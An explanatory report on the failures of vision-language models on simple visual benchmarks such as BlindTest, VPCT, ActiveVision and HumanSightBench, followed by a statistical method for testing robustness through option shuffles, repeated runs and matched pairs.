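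In the first task, the model had to decide whether an object made of several shapes reappeared in a second picture. The whole object might have moved or turned, but in half the cases one of its parts had also shifted separately. No model did significantly better than guessing when the parts were joined. When the parts were scattered, or when the object as a whole stayed in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini improved by 12 to 17 points.

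In the second task, a scavenger hunt, the model saw a grid of coloured shapes, each labelled with the name of another. It had to follow the labels for two to four steps and name the final colour. Only o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better than the 9% they would have got by guessing. Models could read a label perfectly when asked about only one, so illegible text wasn't the problem.

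In the third task, the model had to follow a wire from a numbered port to a component. When all the wires were the same colour, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 27%, compared with 14% for guessing. Nearly every model did better when each wire had its own colour, because it could match the colours at the two ends without following the wire. If a benchmark contained only diagrams with differently coloured wires, a developer might conclude that a model can trace wires when it can only match colours.

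Berman and Deng report human scores of 99.5% to 100%, but this evidence is limited because one person did each task, and only in its main version. The main version of the wiring task had five colours, so the human scores don't show how well people do when all the wires are one colour. People might find that harder too, though they seem very unlikely to score close to 27%.

The version of *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* published at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025 adds GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to the models its abstract lists as barely beating guessing on two of the variants. The leading models of late 2026 seem to have no published scores on these tasks or on BlindTest.

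### Ninety-six per cent, until the buckets turned over

The Visual Physics Comprehension Test, or VPCT, shows how quickly a benchmark can go from hard to nearly solved. Each of its 100 simple drawings contains a ball, some ramps and three buckets, and the question is which bucket the ball will fall into. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports on its *VPCT* web page that three volunteers each got every problem right.

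Geirhos, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in an appendix to *Visual prompt engineering for video models* whether VPCT is now solved. The best models scored below 50% in April 2025. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 91%, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96%, but it scored 4% when the buckets were upside down.

A ball can't fall into an upside-down bucket, so the right answer is presumably that it lands in none of them. The score fits this, because if one of the three buckets had still been right, even random guessing would have given 33%. Gemini probably predicted where the ball would go, as before, and answered with the bucket at that spot. If so, it can still predict a ball's path, but it didn't check whether the ball could enter the bucket.

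The wording of the question may also have contributed to the failure. Epoch AI's standard prompt gives buckets 1, 2 and 3 as the only choices, with no option for "none". If Geirhos and colleagues kept that prompt, a model could have detected the upside-down buckets and still followed the instruction to name one. A person might do the same or object to the question. The result is strong evidence against the broad claim that the model understands such scenes, but the failure could come from how it handles an impossible question as well as from how it perceives the image.

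The drawings can also make models look worse than they are. In their main experiments, Geirhos and colleagues tested video models, which generate a film of the ball rolling instead of answering in text. They turned each drawing into a realistic picture of a billiard ball and wooden shelves, kept the layout, and checked that the puzzle hadn't become easier. Accuracy rose from 41% to 59% for Veo 3.1 and from 56% to 68% for Omni Flash. Giving the scene depth but unnatural textures made no significant difference for most models, so the realistic look seems to matter. These results may not carry over to vision-language models, but they show that a low score on one style of picture, like a high one, may not hold for other styles.

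### The gaps in 2026

Models still score far below people on newer benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7% and adults 94.1% on BabyVision, a set of 388 tasks that draw on skills children develop early, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*.

The gap is much wider on ActiveVision, which Zhang, Tao and colleagues published in July 2026 in *An Exam for Active Observers*. Its 17 tasks include counting closed loops in a tangle of rope, following a chain of arrows and finding every copy of a shape. A program draws each puzzle, and an image generator then turns it into a realistic picture with the same layout. The puzzles use irregular shapes and positions, so a short description in words can't include all the details that matter.

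| | Correct, out of 85 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 4.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 2.4% |
| Three people, average | 81.7 | 96.1% |

With only five puzzles per task, these scores are too imprecise to rank the models. GPT-5.5's 10.6% is consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 19%. But the difference between the models and the people is far too large for this imprecision to explain. The people took an average of 34 seconds per puzzle, and they and the models both had to give exactly matching answers.

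ActiveVision does depend on the picture. Without it, GPT-5.5 got only two of the 85 puzzles right. It also got two right with the picture when reasoning was switched off, so the picture didn't raise its score at that setting. Full reasoning raised the score to nine, at nearly a hundred times the cost.

Letting the models write and run code changed the results much more. Claude Fable 5 rose from 3.5% to 50.6%, GPT-5.5 reached 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 24.7%. The gains were largest on tasks such as matching shapes, where a program can crop and measure. None of the three models solved any of the tangles of loops. In several failures, the code drew a path that visibly jumped to the wrong strand or cut through a hedge, and the model accepted the path.

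The newest results come from HumanSightBench, which Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, published in November. It has 2,876 questions about things such as colours, text, mirror images and charts. Three people had to solve each one correctly before it could go in, and the researchers removed questions that a model could answer without the picture. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score. These are some of its results beside those of an earlier OpenAI model:

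| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 11% | 27.5% |
| Reading the content of text | 17% | 45% |
| Recognising contours | 25% | 69% |
| Tracing lines | 28% | 84% |
| Mirror images | 50% | 80% |
| Recognising grids | 54% | 93% |
| All questions | 37% | 66% |

Line tracing is the closest of these to following a wire, and GPT-6 Astra's 84% suggests a large advance since 2025, but the percentages are consistent with a set of only 25 questions. Counting remains weak, and an overall score can hide that. Only about 130 of the 2,876 questions involve counting, so a model could get all of them wrong and still score 95%.

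A model passes a question if it gets it right at least once in three tries, so the scores overstate how well it would do for a user who asks only once. But Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, so the benchmark overrepresents what models find hard. GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly score higher on a random sample of easy visual questions. If Su and colleagues used the older model to filter questions, its score is artificially low, and part of the newer model's gain over it comes from the filtering.

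Su and colleagues didn't test any Claude or Gemini model. GPT-6 seems to have no published ActiveVision scores, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 seem to have none on either benchmark.

### Uneven ability, or just harder tests?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sees failures like these as signs of what researchers call jagged intelligence. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Mitchell argues that people who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, but an AI model can do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks nearly the same. A model's benchmark accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle even simple variations. The problem is worse with exams designed for people, which rely on assumptions that may not hold for a model, such as that the candidate hasn't memorised much of the internet.

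Mitchell also warns that a model can be right for the wrong reason. One example is a 2018 neural network that classified skin lesions very accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. The colour-matching shortcut in the wiring task is similar. But most of the essay is about language models and text, so it helps interpret the visual results more than it adds evidence about them.

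As soon as BlindTest appeared, the programmer Simon Willison, who writes about language models, responded in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Vision language models are blind* (Willison, 2024). He found the failures interesting and useful to know about, but he didn't think they justified comparing the models to a blind person making educated guesses. He argued that trouble with intersecting lines doesn't make a model blind, just as being unable to count letters doesn't make it useless.

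The paper's results support Willison. Guessing without seeing the images would average 24% on BlindTest, while the four models averaged 58% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 92% of the nested squares right. "Short-sighted", the paper's other comparison, fits better, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o did twice as well on overlapping circles as on overlapping pentagons.

Later progress is another reason for caution, because it showed that the first low scores on these tests were not a permanent limit. Scores on VPCT rose from below 50% to 96%, and Zhang, Tao and colleagues describe many of the benchmarks that prevent models from answering without the picture as now largely saturated. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) introduced a test of spatial relations that was easy for people and hard for most models, but found that reasoning models did surprisingly well.

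Each time models catch up, researchers publish a new test that the models still fail. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but comparing scores across these tests doesn't measure brittleness well. A model that passes BlindTest and fails ActiveVision may have a fragile skill, or a solid one that isn't enough for a harder task.

An informal trial that began in 2024 has the same ambiguity. In the simpler puzzle, models had to say which numbers in a row were above yellow cells rather than white ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong. OpenAI's o1 later got it right, but still failed a picture-book puzzle from a mathematics competition for children in grades 3 and 4. That puzzle involves holes in a page and a reversal of left and right, so it requires much more than locating a coloured cell. GPT-4o had solved only 12% of 50 versions of it, compared with the 4% expected from guessing.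 The o1 result is a single anecdote. Even if it held up, it would show progress on an easy task and failure on a harder one, as we would expect of any learner.

### What separates a harder task from a brittle skill

The best evidence on whether a task is solved comes from changing one thing that shouldn't make it harder and testing the same model on both versions. GPT-6.1's trouble with mazes drawn in a different style is a clear example. VPCT with the buckets upside down is nearly as clear. The ramps and the ball's path are no more complicated than before, but the right answer also changes, and the model may have been following the prompt.

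The wiring task is less clear. Making every wire the same colour doesn't change where any wire goes, but it removes an easy method, so the task may really be harder. The comparison does show that much of the success on colourful wires came from something other than tracing. The comparison between joined and scattered shapes is better in one respect, because there is no obvious reason why joining the parts should make an object harder to recognise. Both comparisons would be more convincing if Berman and Deng had also tested people on every version.

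ActiveVision has no such comparison. The program's original drawings have the same answers as the realistic pictures, but Zhang, Tao and colleagues gave the models only the realistic ones, so we can't tell how many of the failures come from the task and how many from the rope, stones and shadows. The high human score shows that the puzzles can be solved from the realistic pictures, but people may also be much better than models at ignoring texture.

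The errors give some indirect evidence. If a task is hard only because it is long, small errors should build up. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete six steps correctly about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). On the three ActiveVision tasks that ask for a list of things along a path, no model completed even one path in 18 runs, and most went wrong within the first two steps. Length can't explain that, so the models must have had trouble following the path at all.

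The counting errors seem more like a matter of difficulty, since the models undercounted and missed a larger share of the objects as the pictures became more crowded. On two tasks that asked which parts of a pair of pictures differed, some models reported almost no differences. At every reasoning level from medium up, GPT-5.5 missed all the differences and never raised a false alarm, the same result as always answering "none". Such a score shows that the model couldn't do the task under those conditions, but not how close it came.

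In one HumanSightBench example, a speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto". GPT-6 Astra and three other models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", in all three tries. People can read the letters clearly, and the models can read ordinary words in similar bubbles, so the error seems to come from the models expecting a real word rather than from the difficulty of the picture. A model that reads this way would still get full marks on a benchmark containing only correctly spelled words.

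## How should robustness to small changes be tested?

A good test gives a model several versions of the same puzzle and repeats one of them several times. If the answers vary much more between versions than between repeats, the changes to the puzzle probably caused the extra variation. Most of the work is in choosing fair versions and calculating how much of the result could be due to chance.

### What NIST asks of benchmark claims

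In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, on evaluating language models with automated benchmarks. The notice announcing it, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices in three groups: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

In its AI 800-2 draft, NIST recommends that evaluators quantify the uncertainty in a score, share the details behind it and qualify their claims about it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses each practice. NIST separates two sources of random variation: a model may answer the same item differently when asked again, and a different sample of items would have produced a different score. NIST also warns that the analysis may leave out factors such as prompt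 format, which can shift results randomly or systematically.

The Princeton researchers want the final version to make repeated runs and rephrased instructions a basic part of every test. The draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In the researchers' own study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. They tested AI agents on jobs such as customer service, so the finding may not carry over to visual puzzles.

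### Three designs to borrow from

CircularEval is the scoring method of MMBench, a 2023 benchmark of multiple-choice questions about pictures. The tester asks a four-option question four times, moving the top option to the bottom after each attempt. The model gets credit only if it is right all four times. In the row-of-shapes puzzle, "triangle" would be at B, then A, then D, then C. A model that always answers B would be right once and get no credit. Random guesses would earn credit on 0.4% of questions (0.25⁴).

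CircularEval takes little compute, but it tests only four of the 24 possible orders of the answer options. It also never keeps the right option in place while the wrong ones move. LLaVA's switch from Mickey Mouse to Bugs Bunny happened after that kind of change, so CircularEval could have missed it.

Unlike tests that only shuffle the answer options, *DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also varies the pictures. Zou and colleagues wrote 501 maths questions as computer programs. Each program randomly picks new conditions, such as a number, a colour or the shape of a graph, and calculates the right answer. All but 31 of the programs also draw a new picture. The researchers generated ten variants of each question and scored 14 models in two ways. Average-case accuracy is the share of a model's 5,010 answers that are right. Worst-case accuracy, which is the same as all-versions accuracy,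 is the share of questions for which the model gets all ten variants right.

| Model (2024) | Average-case | Worst-case | Agreement between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 35% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 35% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61% | 27% | 93% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55% | 28% | 99% |

The last column comes from asking the same questions five times. If GPT-4o had a 64% chance on every variant, it would have got all ten right about 1% of the time. It did so 35% of the time, which means that it solved many questions reliably and failed others repeatedly. On 22% of the questions, it could solve some variants but gave the same wrong answer to another variant every time. One question shows the graph of $|x-a|$, a V shape with its corner at $a$, and asks whether the function is differentiable at 0. GPT-4o could answer when the corner was at 0, but on most of the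 shifted graphs it still placed the corner at 0.

In DynaMath, twenty students averaged 77%, but they answered only two variants of each question, so we don't know how many people would get all ten right. Their score should therefore be compared with the models' average-case scores. Comparing it with a worst-case score of 35% would make the models look worse than they were.

*SPHINX* (Alam, Chae and colleagues, 2025), a more recent generator, separates a puzzle into three parts: the small shapes it contains, the grid or layout they sit in, and the rule that determines the answer. A program can change one part and keep the others. A checker confirms that every puzzle has exactly one right answer, and settings such as the number of shapes control the difficulty.

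The published benchmark contains 100 puzzles for each of 25 tasks. GPT-5 got 51% right and people got 76%. These scores measure ability, not brittleness. A robustness test needs several versions of the same puzzle, and the program that generated the benchmark could produce them by drawing a puzzle five times with different shapes but the same rule.

### The procedure

Here is how a tester might apply these ideas to the row of shapes.

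1. State the claim. "The model understands space" is too vague to test. "The model can tell which of four plainly drawn shapes is directly left of another, whatever the drawing style and the order of the options" is specific enough. Guidance for outside evaluators from a group of nine countries and the European Union, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), also advises them to name what they leave out. In this case that would include crowded photographs.

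2. List the changes that should alter the answer and those that shouldn't. Do this before running any model. Swapping the triangle and the circle belongs on the first list, and swapping the square and the circle on the second.

3. Generate the versions from a program. The program should store each row as data, draw the picture from it and work out the right answer again for every version. A person who edits pictures by hand will sooner or later forget to update an answer.

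4. Remove items whose wording depends on position. In a set of images, "the second picture" refers to something else after a shuffle. Among options, the usual culprit is "all of the above", which makes no sense at the top of a list. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found options of this kind in 78 of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. "All of these" would survive a shuffle.

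5. Have people solve every version, and show them the picture at the size and quality that the model will receive. Nobody should see two versions of one puzzle, because they might remember their answer. With 200 puzzles in six versions, 18 people answering 200 questions each would give three answers per version. At ten seconds a question, that is ten hours of work in all.

6. Fix the orders beforehand. Draw them at random, save the list and use it for every model, as Facet-Probe did. Otherwise it is tempting to try one more order whenever a model does suspiciously well.

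7. Repeat identical inputs. Use one version of each puzzle and repeat it as many times as there are orders. Mix these calls in with the others so that a busy server or a software update affects both equally.

8. Score the content of the answer and not its letter. Decide in advance what to do with answers that the scoring program can't read. Counting them as wrong is the safer choice for the main score, since a user can't do anything with them either. If another AI model does the grading, people should check a sample of its decisions.

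9. Report the results with margins of error, and publish the individual answers so that others can calculate measures the tester didn't think of.

### Two hundred puzzles in six orders

Suppose a tester follows these steps with 200 puzzles and six orders of the options. All the numbers here are invented. The model gives more than one answer on 48 puzzles, a flip rate of 24%. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ puzzles, the usual 95% margin of error is

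$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.24\times0.76}{200}}\approx 0.059$$

or about six points either way. Halving the margin would take four times as many puzzles, 800. Extra orders wouldn't do the same job, because they change what the flip rate measures.

When the tester repeats each puzzle six times without any change, the model gives more than one answer on 18 of them, or 9%. Subtracting 9% from 24% leaves 15 points that order seems to add. To judge whether luck could explain those 15 points, we need to know which puzzles flipped, and not only how many:

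| | Flipped on repeats | Steady on repeats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped across orders | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Steady across orders | 6 | 146 | 152 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

The 12 puzzles that flipped both times and the 146 that never flipped don't help us choose between the two explanations, so we use only the other 42. If order made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to flip only across orders or only on repeats. A split at least as uneven as 36 to 6 would then occur about three times in a million. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired results.

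The margin of error on the difference, which also depends on the 36 and the 6, is about six points, so order adds somewhere between 9 and 21 points. Treating the two rates as if they came from different puzzles would have widened the margin to seven points, because it would have ignored that some puzzles are unstable under both conditions.

The same test can compare two models or two prompts on the same puzzles, using right and wrong answers in place of flips. Hanna and Feng use it to compare prompts, and apply the Holm correction because each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 results, the strongest must have a p-value of at most 5% divided by 20, the next at most 5% divided by 19, and so on until one fails.

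### How 90% becomes 53%

A model that gets 90% of answers right can have very different all-versions accuracy depending on where its errors fall. With six orders, these are three possibilities:

| Where the errors fall | All-versions accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same tenth of the puzzles, with the same wrong answer each time | 90% | 0% |
| At random, independently in each order | 53% | 47% |
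| Never more than one to a puzzle | 40% | 60% |

The 53% is 0.9 to the sixth power. This model makes a random mistake one time in ten regardless of order, so it would get the same 53% if the tester asked the identical question six times. A sharp fall from average to all-versions accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that a model is sensitive to order. Repeating the identical question helps separate sensitivity from unreliability, though a user might be unhappy with either.

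The number of orders matters just as much. Take the model that errs at random, and suppose that it has one favourite wrong answer for each puzzle. Its flip rate would be:

| Orders tested | 2 | 3 | 6 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 18% | 27% | 47% | 92% |

This model would seem fairly steady in a test with two orders but very unsteady in a test with all 24. Real flip rates usually rise more slowly as orders are added, because real models' errors cluster. In one of Facet-Probe's checks, three orders revealed most of the flips that six did. But the size of the rise depends on the model and the puzzles, so no fixed factor can convert a flip rate from one number of orders to another.

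One way around the problem is to also report pairwise disagreement, which is the chance that two randomly picked answers to the same puzzle differ. Six answers form 15 pairs, of which 5 disagree if one answer differs from the other five, and 9 disagree if the answers split three to three. The model in the table would have an expected pairwise disagreement of 18% for any number of orders.

### Twelve hundred answers from two hundred puzzles

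Testing 200 puzzles in six orders each produces 1,200 answers, but they aren't independent, so calculating the margin of error as if they were would be wrong. How clear or confusing a puzzle's picture is makes the puzzle easier or harder in all six orders. Asking about the same picture again therefore reveals little about how the model would do on other pictures.

If $\rho$ is the correlation between right answers on two versions of one puzzle, $n$ puzzles in $K$ versions are worth roughly

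$$\frac{nK}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.6, the 1,200 answers are worth 300. For an average accuracy of 80%, the margin is then 4.5 points, about twice the 2.3 points that a naive calculation would give. A remedy that seemed to raise accuracy by three points would look significant under the naive calculation when it could easily be luck.

The simplest correction is the bootstrap, which resamples whole puzzles. A computer draws 200 puzzles at random from the original 200 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each puzzle's six answers together, recalculates the score, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error. Hanna and Feng used 10,000 such samples for their flip rates. The bootstrap also works for measures with no convenient formula.

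A statistical model is another option. In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for explicit modelling with tools such as generalized linear mixed models. Such a model can account for differences in difficulty between puzzles when estimating the effect of a change. It requires more assumptions than the bootstrap, but it can handle several kinds of change at once.

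### Scoring matched pairs

So far the tester has only shuffled options, and a model can pass that test without using the picture. Answer-altering changes close this gap, especially if the tester scores each original and its altered version together. Suppose the question is "Is the shape directly left of the star a triangle?" For the original row the answer is yes, and after the triangle and the circle trade places it is no. Here is how four imaginary models would do on 200 such pairs:

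| Model | Single items right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Right on every original and on one altered row in five | 60% | 20% |
| Right 90% of the time on every item, independently | 90% | 81% |

Scoring items in pairs, with credit only when both answers are right, separates the model that always answers yes from the one that guesses, which single-item scores can't do. The third model has the better single-item score but does worse than guessing on pairs, because it gets no credit for giving the usual answer to both items.

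A pair score doesn't show whether the model failed on the original or the altered version, so a report needs to give the accuracy on each separately. The fourth model fails 19% of pairs through ordinary mistakes on either version, while the third model's failures are all on altered versions.

Adding the row in which the square and the circle trade places helps, because that edit also moves two shapes but leaves the answer as yes. If the model fails on both edited rows, the program may have produced pictures that are harder to read. If it fails only on the row with the new answer, that suggests the model isn't getting its answer from the picture.

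### Accuracy and steadiness can move apart

Testing would take much less work if accuracy alone were a good guide to stability. In August 2026, Hanna and Feng tested whether it is, using text questions, four small or older models and several prompting methods. They asked every question with its answer options in each rotation, as in CircularEval.

They also measured whether models did better when the right option stood in certain positions. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when the right option is A, 60% for B, 60% for C and 50% for D. The standard deviation of these four figures, about 7 points, is called RStd. A value of zero would mean that the model does equally well wherever the right option stands. These are some of the results on MMLU:

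| Model | Change in prompt | Accuracy | Flip rate | RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | answer first, see options later | 82% → 82% | 20% → 13% | 2.0 → 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | reason before answering | 82% → 89% | 20% → 13% | 2.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | reason before answering | 59% → 66% | 55% → 53% | 5.6 → 0.8 |

In the first row, the model answered in its own words without seeing the options, and a language model then matched its answer to one of them. This removed more than a third of the flips without detectably changing accuracy. With Llama, reasoning raised accuracy by more than six points, but the change in flip rate was too small to distinguish from chance.

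With reasoning, Llama's RStd fell almost to zero, but its answers still flipped on more than half of the questions. This can happen because RStd is an average over questions. If moving the right option to A helps on one question and hurts on another, the effects cancel out in RStd, but both questions still count as flips. Testing only for a favourite position would therefore have missed these flips.

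A method can also be perfectly stable without being useful. One method in the study hid the options while the model wrote its answer, then chose the option with the most similar text. Its flip rate was zero by construction because the model never saw the options, so their order couldn't affect its answer. But the method lost a lot of accuracy, partly because the software couldn't match some answers to any option.

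The study used no pictures and no leading models of 2026, so its exact numbers matter less here than its finding that the three measures can lead to different conclusions. The same was true of Cheng and colleagues' method for visual questions, which nearly eliminated flips across answer options but left average accuracy unchanged.

### How a careful test can still mislead

Ambiguous versions are the most obvious danger. If a rewording shifts the meaning of a question, a changed answer may be correct. The people in step 5 should catch most such cases if the tester sets a limit on disagreement beforehand and removes the whole puzzle, not just the bad version, when that limit is exceeded.

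However, a puzzle can have a guaranteed right answer and still be hard. One task in SPHINX is to pick which of four repeating patterns has a different kind of symmetry. The checker guarantees a single right answer, but people found it only 48% of the time. Their answers would probably also change between versions of the puzzle, so a model's changed answers on this task are weak evidence of brittleness on simple puzzles.

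A change can also make a puzzle harder without making it ambiguous. Zou and colleagues examined 169 questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got wrong and attributed about 19% of the errors to calculation. They suspect that randomly drawn numbers make the arithmetic more awkward than numbers chosen by an exam writer. The best protection is to treat no version as the original and have the program draw them all from the same range, so that none is systematically harder.

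SPHINX's difficulty settings make this easier for 17 of its 25 tasks. Alam and colleagues put the settings on a common scale from 0 to 1, and every model they compared did worse above 0.75 than below it. They left out tasks such as spotting symmetry, where difficulty depends on the particular shapes and their arrangement. For those tasks, human scores and solving times are a better check on difficulty than any setting.

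Sometimes the model can't make out the picture at all, perhaps because the software shrank it or compression erased a thin outline. Asking the model to name the four shapes from left to right is a simple check, much like the control drawings researchers use with illusions. If it can't name them in the shifted picture, the problem lies in reading the picture rather than in understanding "left of".

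Surprising scores also need to be checked. In SPHINX, Gemini 3 Flash scored 24%, slightly below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small, older model. That could be a real weakness or the result of a fault, such as software cutting answers short or misreading them, and the only way to tell is to examine the raw answers.

Selecting a model's failures can make random errors look like brittleness. If a model errs at random on 10% of 1,200 versions, a tester who collects the 120 failures has a set on which the model scored zero. On a second run, the model would get about 108 of those 120 right. Searching for failures is a good way to find weaknesses, but the tester then has to measure how common they are on new versions chosen without regard to any model's errors.

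A company can update a hosted model without changing its public name. If this happens between the shuffled runs and the repeats, the tester will mistake the difference between two models for an effect of order. Mixing the two sets of calls helps, as does running the same 20 puzzles at the start, middle and end of the test. Each later update also makes the result less current. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons, a group that wants independent certification of AI agents, criticises the NIST draft for having no guidance on when to test again.

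Training on the published versions is the hardest problem to rule out. A generator can keep producing new puzzles, which protects against memorised answers, but a developer can train on the generator's output too. Alam and colleagues did so openly, training four open models on 32,000 puzzles from 20 of their tasks and keeping the other five for testing. Scores rose on the trained tasks, the unseen tasks and outside benchmarks, so at least some of the gain came from a broader skill.

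A model can learn the generator's drawing style along with the task. The board-reading model that Zhang and colleagues trained did far worse on mazes in an unfamiliar drawing style. Testing it on mazes generated by the same program with new random seeds would not have revealed this. Testers should therefore keep at least one drawing style and one kind of change unpublished.

The International Network likewise recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. NIST has begun to offer something similar. Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. But outsiders can't check secret puzzles for ambiguous items. A reasonable compromise is to publish the procedure and a sample of the puzzles, and to release the rest when a new private set replaces them.

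### What to put in the report

A report on a robustness test should state:

- the claim, and what falls outside it;
- the exact model version, the dates, and the settings for temperature, reasoning and tools;
- the kinds of change, the number of versions per puzzle and how the tester chose them;
- how many puzzles the tester removed, and why;
- how well people did on each version;
- average accuracy, all-versions accuracy, flip rate and matched-pair accuracy, with margins based on the number of puzzles;
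- the flip rate on identical repeats, with the same number of runs;
- how many answers the scoring program couldn't read;
- which puzzles and drawing styles remain private.
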